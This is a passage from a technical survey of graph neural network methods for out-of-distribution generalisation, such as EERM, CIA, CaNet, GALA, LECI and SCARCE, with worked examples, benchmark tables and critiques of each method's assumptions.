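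A GNN with L layers predicts a node's label from the nodes within L links of it. This neighbourhood, with its features and links, is the node's ego-graph. *Handling Distribution Shifts on Graphs* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2022) treats each ego-graph as one sample, with the label of its central node. A network of 10,000 nodes then provides 10,000 samples instead of one.

This assumes that a node's label depends on the rest of the network only through its ego-graph. The total loss is then a sum over nodes, as in ordinary supervised learning. But the samples still overlap. In the earlier four-node example, every node's ego-graph for a two-layer GNN is the whole network.

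A node's environment might be a paper's publication year or a social network user's university. The invariant part consists of certain features of the node and its neighbours, rather than a self-contained piece of the graph like a ring of atoms. The same neighbour can matter for one node's label but not for another's.

### Creating environments by editing links

VREx needs at least two environments to compare. Wu and colleagues' method, EERM (explore-to-extrapolate risk minimisation), creates them from a single network. It trains K graph editors, each of which adds and removes links, alongside the GNN that makes the predictions. Each round has four steps:

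1. Every editor picks a few links to change at each node (1, 5 or 10 in the experiments). If the chosen link exists, the editor removes it, and otherwise adds it.
2. The GNN predicts the labels on each of the K edited networks, which gives the losses R₁, …, Rₖ. The node features and labels stay the same.
3. The editors update to make the variance of these losses larger. The method may repeat steps 1 to 3 several times.
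4. The GNN updates to make the variance and the mean loss smaller.

The GNN therefore minimises

Var(R₁, …, Rₖ) + β · (R₁ + … + Rₖ) / K

while the editors maximise the variance term. (Here β multiplies the mean, whereas in the earlier formula for VREx it multiplies the variance.) A link is either present or absent, so the editors cannot learn by ordinary gradient descent. They use REINFORCE, a method from reinforcement learning that makes a random choice more likely if a high reward followed it.

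Wu and colleagues motivate the objective with a small example. A node's label is the average of a stable feature x₁ over its neighbourhood, plus noise of variance 1. A second feature, x₂, is the average label over the neighbourhood, plus noise of variance 1 and further noise whose variance depends on the environment. In a citation network, x₁ might be a paper's publication venue and x₂ its citation count. The model predicts θ₁ times the average of x₁ plus θ₂ times the average of x₂.

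Suppose the further noise has variance 0 in environment A, 4 in environment B and 30 in a new environment. Their formula then gives θ₁ = 0.75 and θ₂ = 0.25 for ERM. The table compares this model with two others, assuming the squared average of x₁ is typically 1.

| Weights (θ₁, θ₂) | Loss in A | Loss in B | Mean | Variance | Loss in new environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75, 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.875 | 0.75 | 0.016 | 2.5 |
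| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

ERM has the lowest mean loss in A and B but the highest loss in the new environment. Wu and colleagues state that only the weights (1, 0) minimise the variance. But the third model, which always predicts 0, also has the same loss in every environment, because the environment affects only x₂. The mean term is needed to exclude it. Among these three models, the weights (1, 0) minimise the objective only if β is below about 0.06, and ERM's weights minimise it if β is larger.

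The general guarantee holds under two assumptions. First, some function of the ego-graph has the same relation to the label in every environment and leaves only independent noise unexplained. Second, the relation between the label and the rest of the ego-graph can change arbitrarily between environments. A model that uses all of the stable information and nothing else then has the lowest possible loss in the worst environment.

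The proof concerns real environments, but the editors can only produce networks with different links. Changing a node's links leaves any misleading information in its own features unchanged. An edit can also change the stable part of a node's neighbourhood without changing its label, which would teach the GNN a false relation.

EERM improved on ERM in most of the original experiments, usually by a few points. One experiment trained GNNs on papers published before 2011 and tested them on later ones. For papers from 2018 to 2020, EERM raised accuracy from 41.53% to 44.88% with a GNN called GPRGNN and from 36.72% to 38.95% with GraphSAGE, though GraphSAGE's accuracy on papers from 2014 to 2016 fell slightly. On Facebook networks from American universities, EERM beat ERM in eight of nine comparisons, but on the University of Pennsylvania's network both scored between 50% and 52% on a two-class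 task. On Bitcoin transactions, EERM improved the detection of illicit payments, but both methods got worse after a dark market shut down, which could not be predicted from the training data. On the structural splits described earlier, EERM ranked close to ERM.

The editors need a lot of memory because each one stores a number for every possible pair of nodes. That is 389 million numbers for PubMed's 19,717 papers, or about 1.6 GB at four bytes each, and 29 billion for all 169,343 papers in Arxiv, or about 115 GB. Training several editors multiplies this, and gradients need further storage. Wu and colleagues used graphics cards with up to 48 GB for their larger experiments. In a later comparison on a 16 GB card, EERM ran out of memory on both PubMed and Arxiv.

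### Why equal losses are not enough

EERM and many later methods for nodes rely on the variance penalty from VREx. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting the Failure of Invariant Learning on Graphs*, examined whether this penalty, or the one from IRM, works when labels depend on neighbours. Their causal model generalises the example above:

Y = Ãᵏ X₁ + noise

X₂ = Ãᵐ Y + noise + environment noise

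Multiplying by Ã performs one round of message passing, which replaces each node's value with a weighted sum of its own value and its neighbours' values. The label Y therefore depends on the stable feature X₁ of nodes up to k links away, and the spurious feature X₂ depends on the labels of nodes up to m links away. Without a graph, Y is just X₁ plus noise, and both IRM and VREx can learn to use X₁ alone.

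With a graph, the model also has to use the right number of rounds. Suppose that X₁ is +1 or −1 and that a node's label is the average of X₁ over ten nodes (itself and nine neighbours), plus noise. In environment A, nine of the ten, including the node itself, share the node's value, so the average is 0.8 for a node with value +1. In environment B, eight of the ten do, so the average is 0.6. The table shows what happens if a GNN averages twice instead of once.

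| | Environment A | Environment B |
|---|---|---|
| Label without noise | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Output after one round | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Best weight on that output | 1 | 1 |
| Output after two rounds | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Best weight on that output | 1.25 | 1.67 |

The two-round GNN uses only the stable feature, but its best weight differs between A and B, so it violates IRM's constraint. A GCN averages once per layer, so it cannot represent the stable solution if it has the wrong number of layers.

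A graph attention network (GAT) is more flexible because it learns how much weight to give each neighbour. It can learn to ignore the neighbours in some layers and so use the right number of rounds. But Wang and colleagues proved that neither IRM nor VREx forces it to do so, because both objectives also have solutions that put weight on X₂. VREx, for example, compares only total losses, so an error from the wrong number of rounds in one environment can offset an error from the spurious feature in another.

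The theorem shows that bad solutions exist but not that training usually finds them, and it covers only a simplified linear network that predicts a number. The experimental results are still consistent with it. On average across four GOOD datasets, IRM scored slightly below ERM, and VREx scored less than a point above ERM.

### Aligning nodes of the same class

Wang and colleagues propose to compare representations instead of losses. Their method, CIA (cross-environment intra-class alignment), adds a penalty to the classification loss:

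λ · average distance between the representations of nodes i and j

The average covers pairs of nodes with the same label but from different environments. In the causal model, two such nodes have the same value of Ãᵏ X₁ apart from noise, while their values of X₂ also differ because of the environment. Using X₂ or the wrong number of rounds therefore increases the distance. Wang and colleagues proved that CIA leads to the stable solution in this model if the part of the neighbourhood that determines the label is alike for all nodes of a class.

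Noisy labels can break that condition, as they do for CIGA. On the two-class coloured digits, for example, aligning images with the same label would favour colour over shape.

Too strong a penalty also destroys useful information, because the easiest way to make representations similar is to make them all the same. On a synthetic four-class dataset with λ = 0.5, CIA's accuracy fell to 25%, no better than random guessing, after about 50 passes through the training data.

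CIA needs environment labels, which most networks lack. A second version, CIA-LRA (localised reweighting alignment), replaces them with information about each node's neighbours. It aligns pairs of same-class nodes that are within a few links of each other, typically two to six, and gives each pair a weight proportional to

difference in other-class neighbours / (distance × difference in same-class neighbours)

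CIA-LRA assumes that the share of a node's neighbours in its own class reflects its stable features, while the mix of other classes reflects spurious ones. It therefore concentrates on pairs of nodes with similar own-class shares but different mixes of other classes. Suppose nodes 1, 2 and 3 all belong to class A, and nodes 2 and 3 are each two links from node 1.

| Node | Neighbours in A | In B | In C | Weight of pair with node 1 |
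|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% | – |
| 2 | 50% | 10% | 40% | (0.2 + 0.3) / (2 × 0.1) = 2.5 |
| 3 | 20% | 40% | 40% | (0.1 + 0.3) / (2 × 0.4) = 0.5 |

Before the method rescales the weights to between 0 and 1, the pair of nodes 1 and 2 has five times the weight of the pair of nodes 1 and 3. CIA-LRA also trains a second GNN to score the links, as DIR does, so that the main GNN can ignore neighbours that do not help determine the label.

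The table gives average OOD accuracy on the four datasets from GOOD: Arxiv, Cora (a citation network), CBAS (a synthetic network) and WebKB (a network of university web pages). Arxiv and Cora have two domains each and the other two datasets have one, so each average covers six splits.

| Method | GAT, covariate | GAT, concept | GCN, covariate | GCN, concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 57.74 | 59.57 | 57.52 | 60.75 |
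| IRM | 57.59 | 59.46 | 57.12 | 60.84 |
| VREx | 58.46 | 59.83 | 57.62 | 60.98 |
| CIA | 59.68 | 60.89 | 58.38 | 61.83 |
| CIA-LRA | 61.94 | 63.03 | 59.79 | 65.31 |

Compared with ERM, CIA scored about 1 to 2 points higher and CIA-LRA 2 to 5 points higher. The gains varied widely between datasets. With GAT under covariate shift, CIA-LRA gained 10.0 points on CBAS and 7.1 on WebKB, which together account for about two-thirds of its average gain. On Arxiv, by far the largest of the four datasets, it gained only about 0.3 points on each split. WebKB scores are also noisy, with a standard deviation of 6 points for ERM and 4 for CIA-LRA.

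CIA-LRA did better than CIA even though it doesn't use environment labels, partly because it has an extra network that scores links. On Cora, removing this network lowered CIA-LRA's average accuracy from 65.42% to 63.39%. Ignoring the mix of other-class neighbours lowered it to 63.22%, and ignoring distance lowered it to 63.64%.

Wang and colleagues also replaced the variance penalty in EERM with the penalty from CIA. Accuracy rose from 47.34% to 57.27% on Cora split by degree and by more than 4 points on CBAS and on Cora split by word, but it barely rose on WebKB. This supports their view that the variance penalty limits EERM's accuracy. However, CIA without the graph editors was more accurate in all four tests, so the environments the editors created were less useful than the ones that came with the data.

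### Correcting for a hidden environment

Another approach treats the environment as a confounder, a hidden common cause of both the ego-graph and the label. Wu, Nie and colleagues (2024), in *Graph Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Causal Intervention*, give the example of predicting which users of a social network like basketball. Having friends who love sport predicts this across networks. Having young friends also predicts it in a university network, where many users are young and many like basketball, but may not on LinkedIn.

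If the environments were known, a standard formula called backdoor adjustment could remove this effect. An ordinary GNN estimates P(Y | G), which weights each environment by how common it is among users with similar ego-graphs. The adjusted version gives the environments the same weights for every user:

P(Y | do(G)) = Σ P(Y | G, e) P(e), summed over the environments e

Here do(G) denotes an intervention on the ego-graph. Suppose half of the users are in a university network, where 70% like basketball and 80% have mostly young friends. In the other half, 30% like basketball and 20% have mostly young friends. Within each half, the friends' ages make no difference to whether a user likes basketball.

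| Friends | Like basketball, unadjusted | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly young | 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30% = 62% | 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 30% = 50% |
| Mostly older | 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 30% = 38% | 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 30% = 50% |

The adjustment removes the misleading relation with age. In real networks the environments are unknown, so Wu and colleagues' method, CaNet, infers substitutes called pseudo-environments. Each layer of the GNN has K branches with separate weights, one for each pseudo-environment. A small estimator uses a node's current representation to assign it a probability for each pseudo-environment. The layer combines the branches' outputs using these probabilities, with random noise added to them during training.

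The training loss is the classification loss plus λ times a penalty for unequal branch probabilities. With three branches, the penalty is 0 if a node has probability 1/3 for each and 1.10 if it belongs entirely to one. It is meant to make the pseudo-environment independent of the ego-graph, as backdoor adjustment requires. If the penalty made the probabilities fully equal, every node would combine the branches equally, and a GCN-based layer would reduce to an ordinary GCN layer with averaged weights. An intermediate setting worked better on Arxiv, where accuracy fell when Wu and colleagues removed the penalty and also when they fixed the branches at equal weights.

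CaNet does not require the pseudo-environments to correspond to anything real. This makes the method easy to apply but weakens the causal argument, because the formula removes confounding only if e is the actual confounder. If the estimator sorted the basketball example's users into two groups unrelated to their network, the adjusted figures would still be 62% and 38%.

CaNet needs much less memory than EERM because its memory use grows with the number of links rather than the number of possible node pairs. Wu and colleagues trained it on Arxiv papers from 2005 to 2014 and tested it on later ones.

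| Method | GCN: 2014–16 | 2016–18 | 2018–20 | GAT: 2014–16 | 2016–18 | 2018–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 56.33 | 53.53 | 45.83 | 57.15 | 55.07 | 46.22 |
| Mixup | 56.67 | 54.02 | 46.09 | 57.17 | 55.33 | 47.17 |
| CaNet | 59.01 | 56.88 | 56.27 | 60.44 | 58.54 | 59.61 |

CaNet's gain on the newest papers is unusually large. Every other method lost about 8 points between the last two periods, while CaNet lost less than 1 with GCN and gained 1 with GAT. The CaNet paper's headline improvement of 27.4% is the relative gain in the last period, where CaNet beat the second-best method, Mixup, by 12.4 points.

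CaNet also did well on citation networks with artificial spurious features. With GCN on CiteSeer, OOD accuracy rose from 74.93% to 94.57%. But ID accuracy also rose, from 85.76% to 95.18%, so some of the improvement probably comes from a more capable network and not from resistance to the shift. On Twitch, with test users from other language regions, CaNet beat ERM by 1 to 2.5 points.

These gains did not carry over to GOOD. When Wang and colleagues ran CaNet on Cora, CBAS and WebKB, it beat ERM in only 8 of 16 comparisons. It ran out of memory on Arxiv in their setup. On WebKB under covariate shift with GAT, CaNet scored 23.81% and ERM scored 31.48%, although CaNet's standard deviation was 15 points.

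### Separating the classes

*CGRL* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also uses branches and alignment. They start by observing that, under distribution shift, the mutual information between a GNN's representations and the labels fluctuates during training instead of settling. They attribute this to classes that overlap because nodes absorb information from neighbours in other classes.

CGRL (causal-guided representation learning) uses several branches, as CaNet does, and adds three terms to the classification loss. One pulls nodes of the same class together. Unlike CIA, it does so for all such pairs, regardless of environment. Another pushes nodes of different classes apart until they are at least a distance γ from each other:

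max(0, γ − distance)

With γ = 1, a pair at distance 0.3 has a penalty of 0.7, and a pair at distance 1.5 has none. The third term reconstructs each ego-graph from the final representations and penalises differences from the version that the GNN first encoded.

Comparing all pairs of nodes takes too much computation in large networks, so on PubMed and Arxiv, CGRL pulls each node towards the average of its class and pushes it away from a random sample of nodes in other classes. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that this can miss variation within a class and hard cases near the boundary between classes.

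On the Arxiv time split, CGRL beat CaNet by 1 to 3 points. On the Cora, CBAS and WebKB datasets from GOOD, it beat CIA-LRA in 15 of 16 comparisons, with an average lead of 2.0 points across all 16. The exception was the concept split of CBAS with GCN, where CGRL scored 85.29%, more than 9 points below CIA-LRA's 94.53%, although Lu and colleagues describe CGRL's result as close to the best.

Some of CGRL's advantage may come from its larger network, which has four or five layers with three or four branches each. Almost all the baseline scores on GOOD are identical to those of Wang and colleagues, who used three-layer GNNs.

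Most of CGRL's gain over ERM seems to come from the reconstruction term rather than from separating the classes. On Arxiv papers from 2018 to 2020, removing the reconstruction term lowered accuracy from 59.45% to 46.77%, close to ERM's 45.83%. Removing the pull between same-class nodes lowered it only to 56.12%, and removing the push between classes lowered it to 57.37%. More stable training also didn't always mean higher accuracy. With GAT on Arxiv, mutual information fluctuated more for CGRL than for CaNet, but CGRL was more accurate.

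### Learned random walks

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Graph Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*, object that methods such as EERM and CaNet look for stable patterns of links, which may not exist. In their example, papers in physics and biology cited most mathematics papers in the 1990s, but by the 2020s many of the citations came from AI papers. The same local pattern of links can therefore surround papers on different subjects at different times.

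The LRW-OOD method learns which neighbours to follow in random walks through the network. A GNN first computes a representation of every node. The method then takes several random walks from each node, moving to a neighbour with a probability that depends on how similar the two nodes' representations are. For example, if a node has two neighbours with similarities of 0.9 and 0.3, scaling these values to sum to 1 gives a 75% probability of moving to the first. An ordinary random walk would choose each with probability 50%.

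A small network turns the nodes along each walk into a single representation. Training favours high mutual information between these representations and the labels and adds a penalty based on risk extrapolation, the principle behind VREx. In a second stage, an ordinary GCN or GAT learns to classify the nodes from the combined representations of their walks.

Sun and colleagues compared LRW-OOD with nine methods on seven datasets and report an average improvement of 3.87% over the strongest earlier methods. Because LRW-OOD still depends on risk extrapolation, it may share the weakness that Wang and colleagues identified in VREx.

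## Can invariance be learned without knowing the training environments?

IRM, VREx and GroupDRO require an environment label for each training graph, which most graph datasets do not include. Some methods therefore generate environments. DIR does this by swapping parts between graphs, and EERM by editing links. This approach assumes that the model can already roughly identify which part is safe to change. Other methods infer environments by sorting the training data into groups, which assumes that the real environments left a recognisable pattern in the data. A few methods do not use environments and identify the invariant part in another way, as CIGA does using similarity between graphs with the same label.

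In *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023) proved that learning invariance without knowing the training environments requires further assumptions, because two situations with different invariant parts can produce exactly the same training data.

### Two worlds with the same training data

The example uses graphs made of two pieces. Piece A is a house or a ring, and piece B is a grid or a hexagon. One form of each piece goes with label 1 and the other with label 0, and both labels are equally common. Within an environment, each piece matches the label with a fixed probability, independently of the other piece.

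In World 1, A is the invariant part and matches the label 80% of the time in both training environments. B is spurious and matches it 90% of the time in the first environment and 70% in the second. World 2 swaps their roles, so B matches the label 80% of the time in both environments, and A matches it 90% of the time in the first and 70% in the second.

| Pieces that match the label | World 1: first | World 1: second | World 1: pooled | World 2: first | World 2: second | World 2: pooled |
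|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 72% | 56% | 64% | 72% | 56% | 64% |
| Only A | 8% | 24% | 16% | 18% | 14% | 16% |
| Only B | 18% | 14% | 16% | 8% | 24% | 16% |
| Neither | 2% | 6% | 4% | 2% | 6% | 4% |

The pooled columns are identical, so a learner that sees only pooled data will produce the same model in both worlds, however much data it has. If that model predicts from A, it is right 80% of the time in any environment of World 1. In World 2, the model could face a new environment where A matches the label only 10% of the time. Environment labels make the problem easy, because in World 1 B's match rate changes between environments and A's does not.

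Generating environments can remove the only stable signal in the data. Suppose part A of each graph is invariant and matches the label 75% of the time, while part B matches it 90% of the time in one environment and 80% in the other, or 85% in the pooled data. If a model mistakes B for the invariant part and swaps the A parts between graphs, A matches the label only 50% of the time in the new graphs, while B still matches it 85% of the time.

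### Two conditions, and why they are not enough

Chen and colleagues add two conditions. One of them, variation sufficiency, requires that every spurious part's relation to the label differ between at least two training environments, while the invariant part's relation stays the same. Otherwise, even a learner with environment labels could not distinguish the spurious part from the invariant one.

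Variation consistency requires the same part to be more strongly tied to the label in every training environment. The formal statement requires only that the two strengths differ, but the explanation adds that their order must stay the same. This excludes the example in the table, where B is the better predictor in one environment of World 1 and the worse one in the other.

Even when both conditions hold, the invariant and spurious parts can swap roles without changing the pooled rates. In the last example, A matches the label 75% of the time, and B matches it 90% and 80% of the time. B is the stronger predictor in both environments, so both conditions hold. B is also stronger in both environments if it is instead invariant at 85% and A matches the label 80% and 70% of the time. The pooled rates are 75% for A and 85% for B in both cases, so a learner also needs to know whether the stronger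 part is the spurious one.

### Inferring environments for molecules

Scaffolds can divide molecules too finely to be useful environment labels. In *Learning Substructure Invariance for Out-of-Distribution Molecular Representations*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2022) point out that the HIV molecules have 19,076 scaffolds, or about two molecules for each. Their method, MoleOOD, instead sorts molecules into a small number of environments, k, which the user sets.

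The first stage trains two networks together. One estimates the probability of each environment from a molecule and its label. The other predicts the label from the molecule and the environment. Training rewards accurate predictions and penalises environment probabilities that differ from a preset distribution, such as the uniform distribution.

The second stage trains the GNN that makes the final predictions. For a molecule G with label y, it minimises

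|log q(y | G) − average of log p(y | G, e) over environments e| + β · average loss over environments

Here q is the final model, which is not given the environment, and p is the first-stage network, which is. The first term is zero if q assigns the correct label the same log-probability as p does on average.

MoleOOD assumes that a few substructures have the same relation to a property in every environment. In the two-worlds example, this assumption guarantees that a stable piece exists but doesn't identify it. The environment-aware network could predict every label perfectly if the graphs were grouped by whether A matches the label, or by whether B does. MoleOOD therefore also has to assume that the grouping that best explains the labels is the one that separates the real environments.

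Yang and colleagues reported that MoleOOD improved AUROC by up to 5.9% over ordinary training (empirical risk minimisation, or ERM) on standard molecular datasets. It also beat methods that used environment labels on five of six DrugOOD datasets. However, when Chen and colleagues ran MoleOOD on six DrugOOD datasets a year later, it scored below ERM on five.

A fixed number of groups may also be too crude for molecules. *Improving out-of-distribution generalization in graphs via hierarchical semantic environments* (2024) measured the similarity of every pair of scaffolds in one DrugOOD dataset. The average was only 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1, but some pairs were much more alike. The method therefore infers environments at several levels and rewards differences between them. This leaves open which features should vary between the groups.

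### GALA's assistant model

RIG takes its comparison between graphs from GALA, a method by Chen and colleagues that does not recover the environments. GALA uses an assistant model trained with ERM. It pairs a graph that the assistant labels correctly with one of the same class that the assistant mislabels, and rewards selecting similar parts from both.

In the example where A matches the label 75% of the time and B 85%, the assistant would learn to predict from B. The table shows, for each piece, how often two graphs with the same label have the same form of that piece.

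| Pairing | Same A | Same B |
|---|---|---|
| Any two graphs with the same label (CIGA) | 62.5% | 74.5% |
| One that the assistant gets right, one that it gets wrong (GALA) | 62.5% | 0% |

CIGA would select B and GALA would select A. GALA's choice is correct if A is invariant and wrong in the exchanged world, where B is invariant. GALA also assumes that the assistant model's mistakes reveal changes in the spurious part. Chen and colleagues include a version of this assumption as a third condition of their theorem, which requires the spurious patterns in the two groups to share no information once the label is known. They argue that GALA also works when the invariant part is the stronger one, because the assistant then learns both parts. But the training data are identical in the two worlds, so the assistant cannot learn one part in one world and both in the other.

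The experiments used synthetic two-piece graphs with three classes. Halder and colleagues later tested RIG on the same design. The comparison included GREA, which swaps parts between graphs much as DIR does, and GIL, which infers environments.

| Method | Invariant 0.8, spurious 0.6 | 0.8, 0.9 | 0.7, 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 77.33 | 51.37 | 42.73 |
| ERM with subgraph selection | 83.84 | 53.37 | 38.28 |
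| GREA (generates environments) | 82.86 | 50.34 | 39.01 |
| GIL (infers environments) | 83.51 | 51.76 | 40.07 |
| MoleOOD (infers environments) | 49.93 | 38.49 | 34.81 |
| GALA | 84.27 | 76.42 | 72.50 |

GREA and GIL did no better than a GNN that selects a subgraph and trains with ERM, apart from small differences in the last column. GALA did much better than the others when the spurious part of the graph predicted the label better than the invariant part did.

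The validation data gave GALA and the other methods some help. In the validation graphs, the spurious part was weaker by 0.2 than in training. When the invariant part had a strength of 0.8 and the spurious part had a training strength of 0.9, the spurious part fell to 0.7 in validation, so validation accuracy favoured models that used the invariant part. For the coloured digits, where GALA also scored far above ERM, the validation images had the same reversed colours as the test images. Such validation data supply the information that is missing in the impossibility argument.

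On the six DrugOOD datasets, GALA beat ERM by 0.8 to 3.8 points.

### LECI and given environment labels

Gui, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Learning of Label and Environment Causal Independence for Graph Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, also hold that generalisation is impossible without extra information. They conclude that methods should use environment labels whenever the dataset includes them, as GOOD and DrugOOD do, or they can be obtained by simple groupings.

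LECI trains two extra classifiers alongside the model that selects a subgraph. One predicts the environment from the selected subgraph, and the other predicts the label from the rest of the graph. The selector is trained to make both fail. Spurious parts carry information about the environment, so making the first classifier fail removes them from the selection. Making the second fail brings in the invariant parts, which carry information about the label. Under FIIF and PIIF, the rest of the graph always contains some information about the label, so LECI gives priority to hiding the environment.

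Besides environment labels, LECI needs two assumptions to hold. The environment must have no effect on the invariant part, and every spurious piece must carry some information about the environment. The two-worlds example violates the second assumption. Half of the graphs in each environment contain a grid and half contain a hexagon, so B alone carries no information about the environment. Only its relation to the label differs between environments. VREx could detect this difference, since in World 1 predicting from B has losses of 0.1 and 0.3 in the two environments, while predicting from A has a loss of 0.2 in both.

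The first assumption can also fail in chemistry. If large molecules contain an active group more often than small ones, the group helps predict the size range, and LECI may discard it for that reason.

The results fit this analysis. The table gives accuracy on synthetic graphs with three types of shift, where the test graphs have an unfamiliar kind of base.

| Shift | ERM | IRM | LECI |
|---|---|---|---|
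| Covariate | 57.56 | 58.11 | 83.20 |
| FIIF | 37.22 | 44.33 | 77.73 |
| PIIF | 62.45 | 68.34 | 69.40 |

LECI beat ERM by 26 and 41 points in the first two rows but by only 7 under PIIF, where its standard deviation also exceeded 7 points. For real molecules, it raised AUROC from 70.37 to 74.43 on the HIV scaffold split, from 57.31 to 65.44 on the HIV size split, and from 72.18 to 73.45 on a DrugOOD assay split.

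Both classifiers are necessary. On Motif split by size, the subgraph selector scored 65.17% without either. It scored 53.57% with only the label classifier, 38.69% with only the environment classifier and 71.43% with both.

### When augmentation changes the label

Methods that generate environments edit a graph and keep its old label, which may no longer be correct. For example, a house motif is a square and a triangle that share one link. Removing that link turns the house into a ring of five nodes, but the graph keeps the label "house". Randomly dropping 10% of all links leaves the house's six links intact only 53% of the time (0.9⁶). In a molecule, changing a single atom or bond can alter the property the model is supposed to predict.

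Several methods try to restrict the edits. Zhang and colleagues describe LiSA, which trains a generator to produce only subgraphs that keep the label. Zeng and Gan (2025), in *Graph Data Augmentation with Contrastive Learning on Covariate Distribution Shift*, perturb only the features their model identifies as environmental and push these features' representations away from those of the stable features. *Score-based Conditional Out-of-Distribution Augmentation for Graph Covariate Shift* (2024) generates new graphs conditioned on a label instead of editing existing ones.

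In *Enhancing Distribution and Label Consistency for Graph Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) distinguish two failures: an edited graph may be unrealistic, and an extracted subgraph may no longer fit its label. Their method, DLG, makes an invariant graph and an augmented graph from each training graph. The classifier uses the invariant graph for its predictions and the augmented graph for extra training.

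For distribution consistency, DLG trains the augmented graph's representation to be close to those of real graphs in its class and far from those of other classes. It also penalises too close a match with the invariant graph, so that the augmentation adds variety. For label consistency, DLG trains the classifier to predict the correct label from the invariant graph and to give similar probabilities for the augmented one. For example, suppose the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 90% on the invariant graph in a two-class task. The label-consistency loss is 0.47 if that label's probability on the augmented graph is 80%, and 1.58 if it is 20%.

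These checks catch edits that make a graph look like another class, but they rely on what the model has learned from the training data. If a base matches the label in 90% of the training graphs, an augmented graph that keeps the base but loses the motif can still resemble its class and receive the expected prediction. DLG therefore assumes that graphs of the same class resemble one another mainly because of their invariant parts. In the two-worlds example, both pieces match the label equally often in the pooled data, so DLG has no basis for choosing between them.

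### Looking for the part that changes least

In *Quantifying Distributional Invariance in Causal Subgraph for IRM-Free Graph Generalization*, Qiu, Zou and colleagues (2025) look for the invariant part of a graph without comparing losses between environments. They assume that a change of environment alters the spurious part more than the invariant part, so the part whose distribution changes least across environments should be the invariant one. For example, a small set of functional groups recurs in many molecules, while the rest of the molecule varies widely.

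Measuring that change directly would require environment labels, so their method, IDG, instead uses the norm of the GNN's representation (the square root of the sum of its squared values). Qiu and colleagues found that the norm was smaller on OOD test graphs than on training graphs. When they replaced a growing share of links at random, the norm and the accuracy fell together. They explain that a trained network responds strongly to only a few directions in its input, which unfamiliar inputs tend to miss.

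IDG scores the links, keeps the top half and trains the selector to minimise

classification loss − 0.1 · log(norm) + 0.01 · compactness term

Doubling the norm lowers this loss by 0.07. The compactness term pushes link scores towards 0 or 1. Training alternates between the selector and the classifier.

IDG avoids the impossibility argument only if the spurious part takes more varied or less familiar forms than the invariant part. In the two-worlds example, A and B each have two equally common forms in every environment, so neither part's distribution changes across environments. A common spurious part could also have a large norm, because the network has seen it often. Randomly replacing links damages motifs as well as bases, so the experiment that does this does not show that the norm can be used to distinguish them.

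IDG had the best score on all but two of the splits in its comparison, but the norm term accounts for a minority of the gain in these two ablations:

| Method | Coloured digits | DrugOOD assay split |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 27.82 | 67.39 |
| ERM with the norm term | 27.34 | 67.48 |
| IDG without the norm term | 49.64 | 76.64 |
| IDG | 55.32 | 80.54 |

The norm term also modestly affected which links IDG selected. On Motif split by base, the share of motif links IDG found rose from 40% to 44%.

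### Learning without class labels

*Implicit Feature Reweighting for Label-Free Graph Generalization* (Yao, Xi and colleagues, 2026) introduces SCARCE, a method that learns representations without class labels. In drug discovery, each of these labels can require a laboratory experiment. SCARCE still needs the training graphs sorted into environments. If the dataset has no suitable groups, SCARCE creates them by clustering representations from another model trained without labels.

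SCARCE first trains an encoder to compress each graph into a representation that a decoder can use to reconstruct it. This discourages the encoder from discarding invariant or spurious features. SCARCE then trains an adversary to predict the environment from the representation. At the same time, it trains the encoder to make the adversary give every environment the same probability, while still training it for reconstruction. Finally, SCARCE freezes the encoder and trains a linear classifier on labelled graphs.

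The adversarial stage shrinks the directions that distinguish environments without removing them. Let u be such a direction, v the classifier's weights and λ the strength of its penalty on large weights. If the encoder shrinks direction u by a factor ε, the effect is the same as using the original representation with the penalty

λ · [‖v‖² + (1/ε² − 1)(v · u)²]

With ε = 0.5, the penalty for using direction u is four times as large as before. The classifier therefore relies more on other features if they predict the label nearly as well. Yao and colleagues state that the penalty must not be close to zero, because the classifier could then undo the shrinking with larger weights. They also require the spurious direction to be separate from the invariant one, because otherwise SCARCE will suppress the stable signal too.

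SCARCE thus assumes, as LECI does, that features that reveal the environment are unreliable. In the two-worlds example, neither piece reveals the environment on its own, so nothing makes shrinking favour the right one. Clustering also assumes that the clusters differ mainly in spurious features. If active molecules share a prominent group of atoms, clustering may separate them from inactive ones, and SCARCE would then make that useful group harder to use.

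On Motif with concept shift and given environments, SCARCE scored 69.6%. The same encoder without the adversary scored 65.9%, and RGCL, an earlier method that also learns without class labels, scored 70.1%. On DrugOOD, with clustered environments, SCARCE had the best score among methods that learn without class labels in 17 of 18 tests. Its average AUROC was 65.3 when the classifier trained on 5% of the labels, 4.1 points above the best alternative, and 66.6 with 20%, 2.7 points above. Yao and colleagues chose the number of clusters and the strength of the adversary on DrugOOD's validation sets, which contain different assays, scaffolds or sizes from the training data.

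## Do these methods beat ordinary training?

Gui and colleagues compared ten methods in 2022 and found that none clearly beat ordinary training (ERM). Later comparisons report larger gains, but the largest are on artificial shifts such as coloured digits. On molecules, most invariant methods gain less than 2 points on average, often within the noise.

### Several prototypes per class

Shen, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Raising the Bar in Graph OOD Generalization*, compared ERM with 15 earlier methods and a new one, MPHIL, on 11 splits from GOOD and DrugOOD. MPHIL uses two GNNs. One computes node representations, and the other computes scores between 0 and 1 that shrink some of the features in those representations. A readout then combines the node representations into one representation z, which MPHIL rescales to length 1.

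Each class has several prototypes, which are also vectors of length 1. The model compares z with all of them and scores each class by its best match:

score of class c = largest value of w · exp(μ · z / τ) over the prototypes μ of class c

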